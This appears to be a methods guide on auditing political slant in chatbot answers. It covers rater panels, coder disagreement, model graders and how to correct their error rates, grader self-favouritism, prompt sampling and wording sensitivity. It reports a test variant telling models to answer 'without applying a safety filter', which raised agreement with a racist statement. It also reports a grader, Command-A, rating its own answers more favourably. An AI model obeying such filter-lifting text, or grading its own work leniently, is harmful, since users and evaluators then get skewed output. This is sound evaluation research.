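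Republicans and Democrats differed more on how strong the slant was than on its direction. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, but Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers repeated the exercise in late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models, and Republicans saw more slant than Democrats in all five, according to Free Systems. Each party also rated the quality of answers that leaned its own way higher than the other party did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers with no perceived slant.

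The researchers also told the models to be neutral. Respondents saw less slant in the new answers, which expressed more ambivalence, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

A single coder could not have produced the party comparison. That comparison is the best evidence that the perceived slant isn't just a Republican grievance, because Democrats would have had little partisan reason to report the slant.

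Westwood, Grimmer and Hall caution that perceived slant is only one of several criteria that companies and policymakers may want to use. Hall told Harrison that the answers users consider neutral may differ from the factually correct ones. Hall thinks accuracy or principle may sometimes have to outweigh perceptions of slant. The researchers don't believe that this difference explains their results, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values and because members of both parties saw slant. That seems reasonable for a question like whether to keep the death penalty, but would be much less convincing for whether vaccines work. Hall's team plans to study questions where the facts are clear.

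An auditor who treats ratings as measurements of the text can also record a slant that isn't there. In Stray and colleagues' panel, conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for answers that gave each side a short paragraph than for answers that argued the conservative side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for balanced answers than for answers that argued the liberal side. The researchers attribute these large drops to raters who disapproved of including the other side at all. One rater rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

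Panels also cost too much for most independent auditors, and Hall says that even companies would find surveys of this size too expensive to run regularly. A lone auditor could instead show a panel only the few answers that most affect the audit's main finding. With 100 raters from each side, the margin of error on each side's percentage would be about ten points.

### Is disagreement an error or a finding?

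When two coders disagree, the cause may be a mistake, or the disagreement may reveal something about the answer they are coding. Content analysts usually assume that each text has one correct code, so disagreement means that someone made a mistake or applied the rules in their own way. On this view, the researcher should tighten the rules, or drop the variable if that fails.

There is good evidence that tightening the coding rules reduces disagreement, up to a point. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers replications of 14 political science papers, with three doctoral students among the coders. Much of the disagreement involved the same difficult texts, and clarifying a vague codebook reduced it. According to the paper, some ambiguity may still remain.

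Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, argue that coders can validly disagree about some texts, contrary to the usual view. Their example is a tweet by the columnist Thomas Friedman during the 2020 campaign: "Trump's going to get re-elected, isn't he?" One coder could say that Friedman predicts a Trump victory, and another that he takes the prediction back by adding the question. A stricter rule would make them agree, but their codes would show a certainty that the tweet doesn't have. Baden and colleagues describe this as "buying reliability at the cost of validity". For such a text, the equation above would have no single *v<sub>i</sub>* to recover.

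To keep this argument from excusing sloppy coding, Baden and colleagues require valid disagreement to be replicable, meaning that new coders should split over the same text again. An auditor can use this as a test. If the coders agree after rechecking their work, somebody made a mistake. If they agree after the auditor adds a missing rule, the codebook probably caused the disagreement, unless the rule only forces a choice, as it would with Friedman's tweet. If new coders keep splitting over the same answer, the answer is probably ambiguous, and if they split along party lines, the auditor has learned something about how different publics read it.

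Some disagreements between coders are replicable but trivial. Baden and colleagues cite a tweet by the politician Stacey Abrams saying that Trump "will likely not win". Coders could record this as a likely defeat or an unlikely victory, which mean the same thing. In such cases the auditor can pick either one.

Van der Velden and colleagues suggest choosing between the two views according to the claim that the researcher wants to make. A study that compares slant across news outlets needs consistent measurement, so it needs specific rules and extensively trained coders. A study of how citizens understand a text shouldn't impose one correct reading. For audits, this might mean:

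| Claim | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|
| "Half of this model's answers gave reasons for only one side." | As error. Clarify the codebook, retrain the coders and test them on new answers. |
| "Model A favours the left more often than Model B." | As error at first. Use coders with opposing politics, and publish any split that remains. |
| "Republicans see more slant in this model than Democrats do." | As the finding. Don't train the raters to agree, and report each group separately. |
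| "People on both sides of the abortion debate approve of this answer." | As the finding. Record each rater's own position on abortion. |

An auditor who codes alone can reasonably attempt the first claim, and perhaps the second if the models differ greatly. One person could not establish either of the other two, however carefully they worked.

An auditor can make even a claim about content without settling on a single code for every answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes reporting bounds that allow for ambiguity. In a simple version, two coders might both call 30 of Model A's 100 answers one-sided and disagree about another 20. The auditor can then report that between 30% and 50% are one-sided. If the range for Model B is 55% to 65%, Model B gave a larger share of one-sided answers, however the disputed ones are settled. If it is 40% to 60%, the ranges overlap,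 and the auditor can't establish from the coding which model's share was larger.

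## Can a language model do the coding?

Many of the audits described so far used a model grader, a language model that applies the codebook in place of a person. A grader can code thousands of answers cheaply, and an auditor who works alone can use one as a second coder. Graders make mistakes, some of them systematic, but an auditor can estimate these errors by coding a sample of the answers by hand and then correct the totals.

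### What the grader receives and returns

For each answer, the auditor's script sends the grader a prompt containing the codebook's rules, the question, the answer and a list of permitted codes. The grader replies with a code. The script then starts a new conversation for the next answer, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Some graders can return a probability too. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so if the codes are single letters, the auditor can record each letter's probability. The grader in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* works this way. It reads two answers to opposing requests and chooses A (the first is better), B (the second is better) or C (they are similarly helpful). If the probability of C is above 0.5, the pair counts as even-handed.

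A pair at 0.51 therefore counts the same as a pair at 0.99. An auditor who stores the probabilities can recalculate the result with other thresholds and pass the borderline pairs to a human coder.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

The results of that evaluation appeared in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The company gave six models 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Some asked for persuasive essays and others for funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

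- Even-handedness: whether both sides got equally helpful answers, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledged counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty. The grader used a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted.
- Refusals: whether the model declined to do what the user asked.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic describes the top four as similar. The Claude models ran with a system prompt that tells them to be balanced, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the test conditions weren't quite the same.

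Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of its answers, and Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%. Anthropic first gave Sonnet 4.5's figure for opposing perspectives as 28%, then corrected it to 35% eleven days later. The correction moved Sonnet from below Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%) to above both.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports similar even-handedness scores for two newer Claude models, 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. When scores are this close to the maximum, a grader that miscodes a few pairs in a hundred can change the order of the models.

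### How impressive is 92% agreement?

Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having other models grade a subsample of 250 prompts by the same rules. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human raters agreed on 85% in what Anthropic calls a similar evaluation. Anthropic concluded that models were "substantially more consistent than human raters".

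These are raw percentages, and most of the pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. The blog post gives only the percentages, but the Anthropic repository also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is 0.76 for Sonnet and Opus, and 0.55 for Sonnet and GPT-5. An agreement of 92% and a kappa of 0.55 would result if each grader called about 90% of pairs even-handed. In that case, out of every 100 pairs, both graders would call about 86 even-handed and 6 uneven, and they would disagree about the other 8. They would agree on fewer than half of the 14 pairs that at least one of them called uneven.

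Anthropic gives no kappa for the human raters, so their agreement is hard to compare with the models'. If half of the pairs they rated were even-handed, 85% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.70, well above the figure for Sonnet and GPT-5. If 90% were, kappa would be about 0.17. Readers could calculate the actual value if Anthropic published the human raters' table of counts.

The same table comparing a grader with a person would be even more useful. Anthropic reports how often graders agreed with each other and how often people agreed with each other, but not how often graders agreed with people.

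Anthropic also correlated the models' overall scores under different graders:

| Graders | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | above 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

These correlations are high, but they rest on only six models. With so few, one extreme score can produce much of the correlation, and Llama 4's even-handedness score was 23 points below the next lowest. Two coders' scores can also correlate highly when one coder is much stricter than the other. To match GPT-5's codes for opposing perspectives, Anthropic had to lower Claude's threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. This implies that GPT-5 found opposing perspectives in many more answers than the published figures show.

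### Why the graders disagreed about Llama 4

The two graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic read the disputed pairs and describes them in an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Claude failed two kinds of pairs that GPT-5 sometimes passed. In the first kind, one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree, without doing what the user had asked. In the second, both sides got a helpful answer, but one was clearly better argued.

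As with human coders, the remedy is to add a rule for such answers and regrade everything. Until someone does that, Llama 4's 66% partly reflects how Claude happened to interpret the instructions.

### Do graders favour their own answers?

Sonnet 4.5 was grading itself and another Claude model. It ranked two competitors above both, so any bias toward Claude models wasn't strong enough to put one first. But such a bias could still have added a point or two to their scores, and only three points separate the top four models.

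*Clash of Languages* tested three other graders for favouritism, using Anthropic's criteria. Each grader had also written some of the answers. For each grader, the researchers compared the share of its own pairs that it called even-handed with the average share of those pairs that the other two graders called even-handed.

Command-A, from the Canadian company Cohere, rated its own pairs 12.9 percentage points higher than the other two graders did. General leniency can't explain all of this, because across the whole set Command-A was at most six points above their average. GPT-5.4-mini (+0.23 points) and Gemini 3 Flash (−0.45) showed almost no favouritism. The Gemini result is weak evidence, though, because the other two graders also passed nearly all of Gemini's pairs, so it had almost no room to rate itself higher.

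Favouritism evidently varies between graders, so an auditor has to test for it. The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a company whose models aren't in the audit. If that isn't possible, the auditor can use graders from two companies and publish both sets of scores.

In the same comparison, Command-A's refusal scores correlated negatively with those of both other graders, apparently because it applied the five-point scale in reverse. An auditor can catch this error quickly by having the grader score one flat refusal and one full answer before coding starts.

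### Graders can differ widely, or agree and be wrong

Even without favouritism, two graders can apply the same rules very differently. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini rated 85.9% even-handed and GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2%, with a kappa of 0.28. Gemini found about five times as many uneven pairs. All three graders agreed that the problem was worst for gender, immigration and climate change, and they agreed on which side usually got more help. An auditor could defend those two findings, but not any single figure for how often the models were uneven.

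Agreement between graders can also be misleading if they share a political bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three graders that had seemed to differ politically in the researchers' own tests: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. Their agreement was excellent, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.91. The researchers then gave them three control texts, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced. The graders told the three apart, but they didn't place the balanced text at the centre, and they strongly penalised the right-leaning one. Three texts are too few to measure the size of the bias, but the result shows that adding more graders won't necessarily average it out.

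Sakhawat and colleagues ran a larger test in which 26 models rated 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. In the latest version of the paper, the models correctly labelled far-left articles 19.2% of the time and far-right articles 2.1% of the time. Both percentages are based on few articles. The far-left figure comes from just three, which all 26 models rated, so about 15 of 78 ratings were correct. The far-right figure comes from 28 articles.

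The less extreme categories are better evidence because they contain far more articles. The models correctly labelled 42.4% of "left" articles but 25.5% of "right" ones, and 31.4% of "lean left" articles but 19.9% of "lean right" ones. On average, they placed articles about a quarter of a point too far left.

Some of these errors may come from the reference labels, which describe the outlet rather than the article. A plain report of a court ruling counts as far right if a far-right site published it, and a model that calls it centrist is marked wrong. The study is a reason to check graders for uneven errors, but it doesn't establish how uneven those errors would be on chatbot answers.

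The models' own scores on political quizzes didn't significantly predict their labelling errors. With only 26 models, the study could have missed a modest relationship. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that the errors of a left-leaning grader and a right-leaning one will cancel out.

A better check is to change only the political side of a text and see whether the score changes with it. *Poli-Bias* did something similar by hiding country names in answers about international conflicts. Claude's scores barely changed, with an agreement of 0.97 with the original scores, compared with 0.99 when it graded the same answers again. For domestic politics, the auditor could write pairs of mirrored answers, one for each party, and check that the grader gives them mirrored scores.

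### Choosing the grader can mean choosing the result

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a study's conclusion changes when a model does the coding. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with human labels and again with the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos are further right on economics than Labour ones.

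With the best models in the study, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, meaning that they differed from those based on human labels. With small models, half were wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% under some set-ups for classifying ideology and framing, which are close to what a political audit requires. Better models reduced the risk but did not remove it. Today's best models are much stronger than those in the study, so the rates may well be lower now.

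The danger is greater if a researcher wants a particular answer. By choosing among the available models and a few paraphrased prompts, a researcher could have produced a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and a significant result in the opposite direction for 68.3% of the real effects.

Baumann and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. These results are compatible because no style of prompt is reliably safer than another, yet each paraphrase gives slightly different labels, so someone who tries several can keep the most convenient set of labels. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

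In the study, agreement between human coders did not correlate with the risk of a wrong conclusion, so an auditor can't infer from high agreement that a language model will also code well.

### Correcting the total by hand

An auditor who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a grader catches 95% of one-sided answers but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If 400 of 1,000 answers are one-sided, it flags 380 of them, plus 60 of the other 600. The measured rate is then 44%, although the true rate is 40%.

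Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing this calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.44 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.40$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that the grader flagged as one-sided, *q<sub>1</sub>* is the share of one-sided answers that it flags (its sensitivity), and *q<sub>0</sub>* is the share of other answers that it does not flag (its specificity). The estimate of the true share of one-sided answers is *θ*.

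To estimate the error rates, the auditor draws a random sample of answers and has people code them without seeing the grader's codes. A sample of 200 might give:

| | People: one-sided | People: not one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 76 | 12 |
| Grader doesn't flag it | 4 | 108 |

The sensitivity is 76 / 80, or 95%, and the specificity is 108 / 120, or 90%. A simpler correction uses only the difference between the grader's and people's totals. In the sample, the grader flagged 88 answers (44%) and people flagged 80 (40%), so the grader's figure was four points too high. Subtracting four points from its figure for all 1,000 answers again gives 40%. *More power to you* (2023) used this kind of adjustment for randomised trials in which the outcome is a piece of writing.

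The sample used to check the model against human coders should be random. In *Poli-Bias*, two people coded 50 pairs of answers, half chosen at random and half chosen because they were especially contentious. Across all 50 pairs, the weighted kappa was 0.75 between the two people and 0.50 between Claude and the people. On the random half, these figures were 0.81 and 0.69. A set of hard cases is useful for improving the codebook, but it overstates the grader's usual error rate.

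Correction matters most when the category is rare. If only 5% of answers were truly one-sided, the same grader would report about 14%.

### Is the grader worth using?

The hand-coded sample adds uncertainty of its own. With the numbers above, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 46%. If the auditor had ignored the grader and used only the 200 hand-coded answers, the interval would have been about 33% to 47%. Grading the other 800 answers narrowed it by roughly one point at each end.

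Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a grader must be to beat hand-coding alone. A grader that is equally accurate on one-sided answers and on the rest must be right more than about 85% of the time, even when the two kinds are equally common and the auditor can grade unlimited answers. If only 10% of answers are one-sided, it must be right about 93% of the time. On one benchmark of human preferences, none of the seven graders they tested was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

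Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Using 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers found nonexistent effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Correction methods reduced false findings to the expected level, but made researchers miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects.

All of these methods assume the human codes are correct, so any bias in those codes also biases the corrected results for all 1,000 answers. Two people should therefore code the sample separately and settle their disagreements before anyone calculates the grader's error rates.

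### Error rates can differ between models

Auditors often assume that a grader makes the same errors for every model. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses three graders to score how far answers shift when users reveal their politics. It assumes that any grader bias is roughly stable across conditions, so the bias would cancel out of the comparison. But if users' opinions also make the answers longer or more deferential, the graders might make different errors on them.

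Suppose 40% of Model A's answers are one-sided and 35% of Model B's are. The grader catches 95% of the one-sided answers from both models. It wrongly flags 10% of A's other answers but 25% of B's, perhaps because B states the opposing case in a single clause that the grader tends to miss. It reports 44% for A and 49.5% for B. If the auditor corrects both figures with A's error rates, A gets 40% and B gets 46%, so the less one-sided model still looks worse. Correcting B's figure with B's own error rates gives the true 35%.

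Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data from exam questions with known answers. Fiedler measures a grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on another's. Using the same correction for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. A shared correction magnifies any mismatch between models more when the grader's quality is lower.

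Grading quality can also depend heavily on the grader. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), two graders compared answers from Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. By Fiedler's measure, one grader scored 0.43 and the other 0.14.

Fiedler advises auditors to estimate the grader's quality separately for each model, with confidence intervals, before making any correction. If the estimates clearly differ, each model needs its own correction. If they don't, the sample may still be too small to show a real difference, so a near-tie between models remains doubtful.

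The simpler correction, which subtracts the gap between the grader's figure and the human one, works well here if the auditor draws a separate random sample from each model's answers. Fiedler found that a refined version, PPI++, performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when graders were poor. But auditors can't safely reuse old samples with the simpler correction. Lee and colleagues show that it goes wrong if one-sided answers are more or less common in the hand-coded sample than in the audit, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula still works as long as the grader's error rates haven't changed.

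Hand-coding 200 answers for each of six models adds up to 1,200 answers, which is worthwhile if the audit has collected 50,000. An audit as small as the Post's has too few answers per model to estimate a grader's error rates, so it is better to code them all by hand.

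## Which prompts should be asked, and how many?

With accurate coding, an auditor knows how a model answered the prompts in the audit. A headline such as "chatbot leans left on 80% of political questions" also covers questions that nobody asked. To support that claim, the auditor must say which questions it covers (the population, in statistics) and use a rule to choose which of them to ask.

The set of questions an audit draws from can change the score even if nothing else changes. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* compared six models' answers to 1,540 Pew survey questions with those of Democrats and Republicans. The models were closer to the Democrats on 57–63% of all the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. Both results are correct, but readers would get a different impression of the models depending on which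 one they saw.

An audit's result also depends on its mix of topics. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, found that the larger models they tested favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but also law-and-order policies usually associated with the right. The models had no consistent preference on migration. Suppose a model takes the left's side on 80% of environmental questions and 30% of questions about crime. An audit with 20 environmental questions and 10 on crime would report 63% overall, and one with the numbers reversed would report 47%.

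A usable definition might be "every proposal that parliament voted on in 2026", or "every policy question in these two polling archives since January 2025". The auditor then numbers the list and has a computer pick questions at random, perhaps a fixed number from each topic. Picking by hand is riskier, because an auditor tends to remember the questions to which a model has already given striking answers.

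### Where can the questions come from?

No complete list of political questions exists. Each available source has its own gaps:

| Source | How a question gets onto the list | What the list tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | A party decides to campaign on it | Subjects that parties avoid, and views no party holds |
| Opinion surveys | A pollster thinks it worth asking | Very recent or local disputes, and anything that is hard to ask in a fixed format |
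| Voting-advice tools | Experts expect it to separate the parties | Matters on which the parties agree |
| Parliamentary motions | A politician proposes it | Matters that parliament doesn't vote on |
| News coverage | Journalists write about it | Slow-moving problems |
| Real user requests | People type it into a chatbot | Requests from users whose conversations stay private |

Parliamentary motions come closest to a complete list of prompts. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 Dutch motions from 2022 to 2024 and 10,584 Norwegian ones from 2018 to 2024, along with the parties' votes. They also built a Spanish set of 2,480. They included every motion voted on in each period, so their own views couldn't influence the selection. A voting-advice tool, by contrast, contains only 20 to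 65 statements that somebody chose. They kept only the part of each motion that demands action, because the preamble often argues for that action.

However, a list of motions has its own slant, because parties that propose more motions supply more of the questions. Parties also sometimes vote tactically, and few people ask a chatbot to vote on a motion.

Surveys and quizzes reflect the disputes of the country they come from. For an audit in Pakistan, *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) adapted the Political Compass Test and chose 11 topics that matter there, including blasphemy laws and language policy.

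Choosing issues from news coverage can slant the list. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) grouped 13,374 articles by subject and selected 60 issues, half from American coverage of China and half from Chinese coverage of the United States. Each country is therefore represented largely by what its rival's press writes about, such as Chinese cyber-espionage and American gun violence. The list suits a study of how models handle the rivalry, but it would be a poor sample of either country's politics.

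### Combining topics, tasks, directions and wordings

To turn a list of topics into prompts, the auditor can use a crossed design, which combines every topic with every task, every direction (for, against or neutral) and every wording. With 50 topics, four tasks, three directions and two wordings, that makes 1,200 prompts. Because every topic appears with every task, the auditor can compare essays with speeches knowing that they cover the same topics. If the audit asked for essays about abortion and speeches about tax, the auditor couldn't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the topic. The Swedish study described earlier crossed its proposals with its writing tasks for this reason.

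That study's design resembles that of the earlier *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which built both its topics and its tasks from real requests. The team started with the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations in five public collections, and used filters and GPT-4 to find about 32,000 English messages on political subjects. They then used software to group similar messages, and turned the groups into 212 issues, from AI regulation to the Yugoslav Wars.

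For the tasks, four graduate students turned 8,700 political requests for writing help into 3,916 templates. They replaced the subject of each request with a blank and removed any slant, but kept the user's spelling. For example, "a positive poeem about trump getting indicted" became "a poeem" about whichever issue fills the blank. Each of the 212 issues has a neutral version ("capitalism"), a positive one ("capitalism being good") and a negative one ("capitalism being bad"), so the full set has 212 × 3 × 3,916 prompts, or about 2.49 million. The team tested eight models from 2024 on a subset with 1,000 templates and collected five answers to each prompt.

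A model grader sorted the answers into the categories that the Swedish study later used, from "only pro" to "only con". Röttger and colleagues count a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral prompts fall into one category. GPT-4o-mini had a default stance on 180 of the 212 issues, staying neutral on 69 and taking a side on 111. Some of the 111 are unsurprising, because the list includes domestic violence and racism. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote positively about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion. An auditor who tested only one of these issues could have concluded either that the model takes sides or that it is neutral, depending on the issue.

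The positive and negative versions of the prompts revealed a second kind of bias, which an audit with only neutral prompts would have missed. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote a positive text on request for 167 issues and a negative one for 197. Part of the gap probably comes from issues like murder, which a model should be reluctant to praise. But the more positively the model wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a purely negative text on request.

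IssueBench is more realistic than a quiz, but it doesn't represent all users, only those whose conversations ended up in research collections. It also leaves out about 39% of the political messages because they didn't fit into any group of at least 15. Every issue counts equally, although the groups ranged from 15 to 540 messages. Equal weights are right for measuring how many issues a model takes sides on, but common issues should count for more when measuring how often users get a one-sided answer.

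The comparison with voters covers only a small share of the study's issues, the 20 that matched questions on iSideWith, a website where volunteers vote on policies. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of those 20.

An independent auditor can use this design without millions of prompts. Lim and Röttger combined 100 of the templates with their 60 issues, three directions and two languages, for 36,000 prompts. If that is too many, the auditor can test a sample of the combinations. *Navigating the digital spectrum* did this with the Political Compass Test. Its prompts varied in language, instructions, answer format and other features, which gave 134,400 possible combinations when the prompt also assigned the model a political role. The researchers sampled 300 combinations at a time, using each option of a feature about equally often, and ran all 62 of the test's statements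 under each combination. Such a sample is enough to estimate the average effect of each feature, but not to find every pair of features that has an unusual effect together.

### How far does rewording move the answers?

Ceron and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 239 statements from voting-advice tools in seven European countries. They paraphrased each statement, negated it and rewrote it to mean the opposite. They also used six different instructions, swapped the order of the answer options, and collected 30 answers to each prompt. A consistent model should give the same answer to a statement and its paraphrase, so kappa, a measure of agreement, should be near 1. It should switch sides when the statement is negated, which makes kappa strongly negative.

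| | Same answer under all six instructions | Kappa, paraphrase | Kappa, negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 35.9% | 0.52 | −0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.3% | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 66.9% | 0.66 | −0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.8% | 0.63 | −0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.8% | 0.65 | −0.30 |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.8% | 0.89 | −0.36 |
| Six students | not tested | 0.90 | −0.69 |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values it learns in training. The largest Llama model handled paraphrases as well as the students did, but all the models did far worse than the students on negation. Ceron and colleagues concluded that only the two biggest models reliably leaned left. These models are now very old, so the figures are useful mainly as a warning about small models.

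A trivial change in wording can flip a small model's answer. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether "innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures". The model answered no, but its answer changed to yes when they reworded the statement to refer to a person who had committed no crime and didn't need to be anxious.

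Faulborn and colleagues made their 30 prompt versions of each of 89 statements by combining ten openings, such as "Please respond to the provided statement", with three forms of the statement: the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite. Models trained to follow instructions stayed on the left under nearly every opening, though how far left GPT-3.5 was varied a lot. Model versions without that training were far less stable. For example, one Llama model looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt asked for a response.

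The choice of questionnaire also mattered. GPT-3.5 looked more biased on the Political Compass Test than on questions from the World Values Survey, an academic survey. It agreed with the Compass statement that people who refuse work shouldn't expect society's support, but also with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone. Which side the model appeared to be on for this topic therefore depended on the questionnaire.

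In the Dutch and Norwegian voting study, Chen and colleagues left the motions unchanged and reworded the instruction to vote in five ways, for instance by replacing "for" and "against" with "support" and "oppose". Small models changed their votes on a noticeable share of motions, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. Even so, each model, including the small ones, agreed with almost the same parties as before. Changes in opposite directions can largely cancel out over thousands of motions, but auditors can't rely on that with only 30 questions.

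*Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, covers eight newer open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. On the Compass's scale from −10 to +10, changing the language often moved the score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and instructions and answer format had effects too. The study also documents several ways in which a test can fail:

- A model can look centrist because it isn't responding to the questions. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but only half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, exactly what chance would produce. For the 27-billion-parameter version, about 70% did.
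- An instruction can push a model to agree. One variant told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In conversation, this raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a four-step scale.
- Asking a model to reason first can move its score. Qwen models moved 0.33 points to the left on economics in their reasoning mode, although the two modes also differed in other settings.

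Model size explains much of the disagreement between these studies, since small models' answers often depend more on a prompt's form than on its content. Answer format explains some of the rest. If a model must choose between "yes" and "no", a rewording that lowers its probability of "yes" from 51% to 49% can reverse its answer, whereas in free text its answer might be hedged both times. Faulborn and colleagues found that prompt openings that demanded a rating from 1 to 5 shifted scores much more than other openings did, but not in a consistent direction.

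Larger models' answers can still change when the prompt changes more substantially, as GPT-5.5's did when the critic removed the Post's system prompt. An auditor who tests a strong model should therefore vary the task and the length and format of the answer, as well as the wording of the prompt.

### What if a model agrees with everything?

Some models favour one answer regardless of the question. In Haller and colleagues' main test, the base version of the OLMo model answered "no" all 1,222 times. A questionnaire can make such a model appear to have a political position when it has none.

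On the social axis of the Political Compass Test, a model can get a political score just by giving the same answer to every statement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructed the test's scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. On the economic axis, agreement moves the score to the left for nine statements and to the right for nine, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. On the social axis, agreement moves the score one way for 31 statements and the other way for only 12, so a model that always chose "strongly disagree" would score about 4.4 points from the centre, on an axis that extends 10 points each way.

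A weaker tendency to agree also shifts the score. If a model strongly agrees with a random 60% of statements and strongly disagrees with the rest, its expected social score is about 4.4 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.9 points from the centre, which is more than the typical effect of changing the language.

Shuffling the answer options helps if the model picks whichever comes first, but not if it tends to agree, because it will choose "agree" wherever it appears. To offset that tendency, the auditor needs equal numbers of left-worded and right-worded statements, or an opposite for every statement, as Faulborn and colleagues used. Under their formula, a model that agrees with everything has a bias of 1 on each side and a score of (1 − 1) / 2, or zero. The auditor should also report how often the model agreed with both a statement and its opposite, so that readers don't mistake this zero for moderation.

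Voting-advice tools can have a similar problem. In Ceron's data, left-wing and centrist parties tended to agree with the statements and right-wing parties to disagree, so a model that always agreed would have seemed to side with the left and centre. The team therefore analysed the models' agreements and disagreements separately, and found that the models were closest to left-wing parties in both.

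### How much can 30 questions establish?

In the Post's audit, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers to 24 of 30 questions. If the questions were a random sample from a much longer list, the share for the whole list could be somewhat higher or lower than 80%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the plausible range:

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

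Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For GPT-5.5, with 24 one-sided answers out of 30, the range is roughly 63% to 90%. Under this assumption, it is safe to say that most of its answers were one-sided, but the 80% figure is only approximate. For Claude Opus 4.8, with 13 out of 30, the range is roughly 27% to 61%, so the Post's data can't show whether Claude was one-sided on a majority of such questions.

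The evidence that GPT-5.5 is more one-sided than Claude is stronger than the models' wide ranges suggest, because both answered the same questions and only those on which they differed matter. GPT-5.5 had 11 more left-only answers than Claude, so it was the only one-sided model on 11 to 17 questions, and Claude was the only one on zero to six. The evidence is weakest if the split was 17 to 6, but two equally one-sided models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time.

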